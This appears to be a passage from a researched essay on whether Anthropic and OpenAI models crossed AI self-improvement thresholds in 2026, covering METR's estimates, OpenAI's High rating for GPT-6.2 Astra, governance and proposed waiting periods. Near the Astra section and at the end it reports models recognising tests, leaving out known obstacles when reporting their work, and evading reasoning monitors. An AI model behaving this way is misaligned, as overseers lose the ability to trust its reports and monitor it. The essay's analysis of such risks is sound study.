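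The rule also refers to the pace of "AI progress" without specifying whose progress counts. With all developers' models included, METR's estimate was 1.4, and Epoch's public index shows no recent acceleration. Counting only Anthropic's models seems closer to the rule's purpose, since a self-feeding loop could begin inside a single laboratory.

The phrase "the rate we'd expect" is unclear too. If Anthropic means the rate it would expect without AI's help, METR's central guess of 1.7 is below 2. If it means the rate it would expect from past trends, the guess about AI's share matters much less, because the second condition requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

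The remaining condition, that more acceleration is likely, has the weakest evidence. Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up more and more by default, and METR thinks further acceleration is possible, but a loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Taken together, the published figures make a crossing plausible but don't establish it, which is close to what "may imminently" means.

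In his reply to METR on 5 November, which ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover where the company stands in relation to its policy and what new safety and security measures it is taking. News coverage since then does not appear to show that Anthropic has published the analysis or declared the threshold met.

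### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI did declare a crossing that month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

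If OpenAI still defines High as it did in 2025, the rating means that Astra helps each researcher about as much as a capable engineering assistant would. That level of usefulness does not imply that OpenAI's models are improving faster, much less that each improvement speeds up the next. The company's figures from the summer fit this reading well, since its agents did a lot of work but often needed a person to step in.

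The High level is the easiest of the six thresholds to support with evidence, because a company can compare its researchers' work with and without the model. But the usual difficulties of measuring uplift still apply. OpenAI's baseline is how researchers worked in 2024, and the longer they work with AI, the harder it becomes to estimate what they would have achieved with their 2024 methods.

Other findings in the card are reasons to be cautious about any rating that depends on tests or on a model's reports of its own work. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test could be rated too low. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which could make their research look more successful than it was. Zvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the threshold was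 crossed "rather than dodging", but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

### Why a verdict can be wrong

A company can honestly reach the wrong verdict, because its analysts have to make choices that the threshold doesn't settle. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on what it assumed about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who picked one of them could get an estimate above or below 2. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include the uncertainty from this choice, since it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score.

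The measured trend also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic calculated the change in its trend using only models that set a new company record. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored only one point above the old trend line, but it did not count because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Under that rule, one exceptional model steepens the line, and an ordinary model released soon afterwards cannot flatten it. The rule is reasonable for tracking the best a company can do, but it makes a single jump look like a change of pace until later records show otherwise.

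It is even harder to determine how much of a speed-up came from AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's rule excludes acceleration from extra staff. Another said that staff now test far more ideas because AI spares them the day or two of coding that used to put them off some experiments. Both could be right, since extra staff and faster coding would each increase the number of experiments. Whoever writes the verdict has to decide how much weight to give each account.

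At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, McCandlish, make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

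The rule on external review is partly circular. Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, but a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold. A company that wrongly concluded "not crossed" would not have to get the review most likely to catch the mistake. The Trust can ask for a review even when the rule doesn't require one, but Zvi reports that it did not for the August report. METR examined the section on automated research anyway, which is how the public learned of the difference between the two versions.

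Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR issued an updated review of Anthropic's February report to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

Companies have commercial reasons both to say that a threshold is near and to deny it. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the share filing that the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who believe this will pay more for a company that seems close to success. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value at over a trillion dollars. But admitting that a threshold is near can bring regulators, worried customers and expensive precautions. According to Constantin, the new monitoring that OpenAI introduced as its Astra model approached a critical level in cybersecurity adds about 20% to its use of compute.

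The type of document matters too. Anthropic wrote "not yet" in a safety report and "may imminently" in a prospectus less than three months later. AI progress during those months could explain the change, but so could legal caution. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, while a warning about something that never happens does it little harm, so lawyers would want the sentence in the prospectus even if a crossing were fairly unlikely. "May" gives no probability, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

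Redaction makes all these problems harder to detect. Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold information for legal reasons and to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Since July it has had to disclose whenever it redacts something, so readers know where text is missing but not whether it would raise or lower their estimate.

### What happens after a crossing

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The 2026 version has no such general commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

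Under Anthropic's current policy, crossing the research threshold obliges the company to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it has shown that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with comparable models have strong protections, it must match those protections before going ahead. Neither situation seems likely to apply in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has drawn level with Claude Fable on Epoch's index, which makes a clear lead hard to prove, and one such competitor with weak protections is enough to rule out the second situation. Anthropic could therefore cross its threshold and continue development, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

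A crossing would have other effects. The company plans to:

- work on unusual and ambitious ways of protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from its own staff
- test systematically how its models behave, and try to deceive its own tests to see whether they work
- publish reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer

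Reviewers would see the report within a week of the board seeing it and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were justified. These public comments may be the most valuable consequence for the reader. Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but it may make that determination after the model has become dangerous.

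In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the difference between a High and a Critical rating was much larger than the labels suggest. A High rating required stronger security and safeguards before release, and OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with its strongest safeguards so far. A Critical rating was meant to halt further development until OpenAI had worked out adequate protections.

Unlike these measures, a waiting period would act directly on the loop if it kept a new model out of capability research until evaluators had examined it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have the newest model's help for 76 of every 90 days. With a 60-day wait, they would have it for 30, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one generation behind. If AI then shortened each generation to 30 days, the 14-day wait would take up almost half of the cycle, and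 the 60-day wait would keep researchers two generations behind. A fixed wait therefore restricts research only a little while progress is slow and much more if it speeds up sharply, without anyone having to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

Such a rule would also have weaknesses. Older models could continue to speed up research during the wait. A company might avoid the wait by describing a new model as an update to an old one. Developers not subject to the rule would gain on those who were, so a company that adopted a long wait alone would face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause.

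Amodei wants Congress to pass a law to deal with that pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes minimum requirements for all developers, including independent audits of risk reports and giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. States could still impose stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi supports much of this but objects that a company could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without revealing anything useful. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one document to comply with California's law and treats a separate policy as its real one. He also finds that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

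OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the industry to agree on a series of capability levels, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each one. They suggest perplexity as one measure. Developers could apply these thresholds without establishing why a model had improved or how fast it would have improved without AI, which is what makes Anthropic's threshold so hard to apply. But passing one would be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because a model could reach a given level quickly or slowly, with or without AI's help.

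Altman and Brockman want the first level to prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's most recent results suggest this would be a demanding test. In some evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the previous Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
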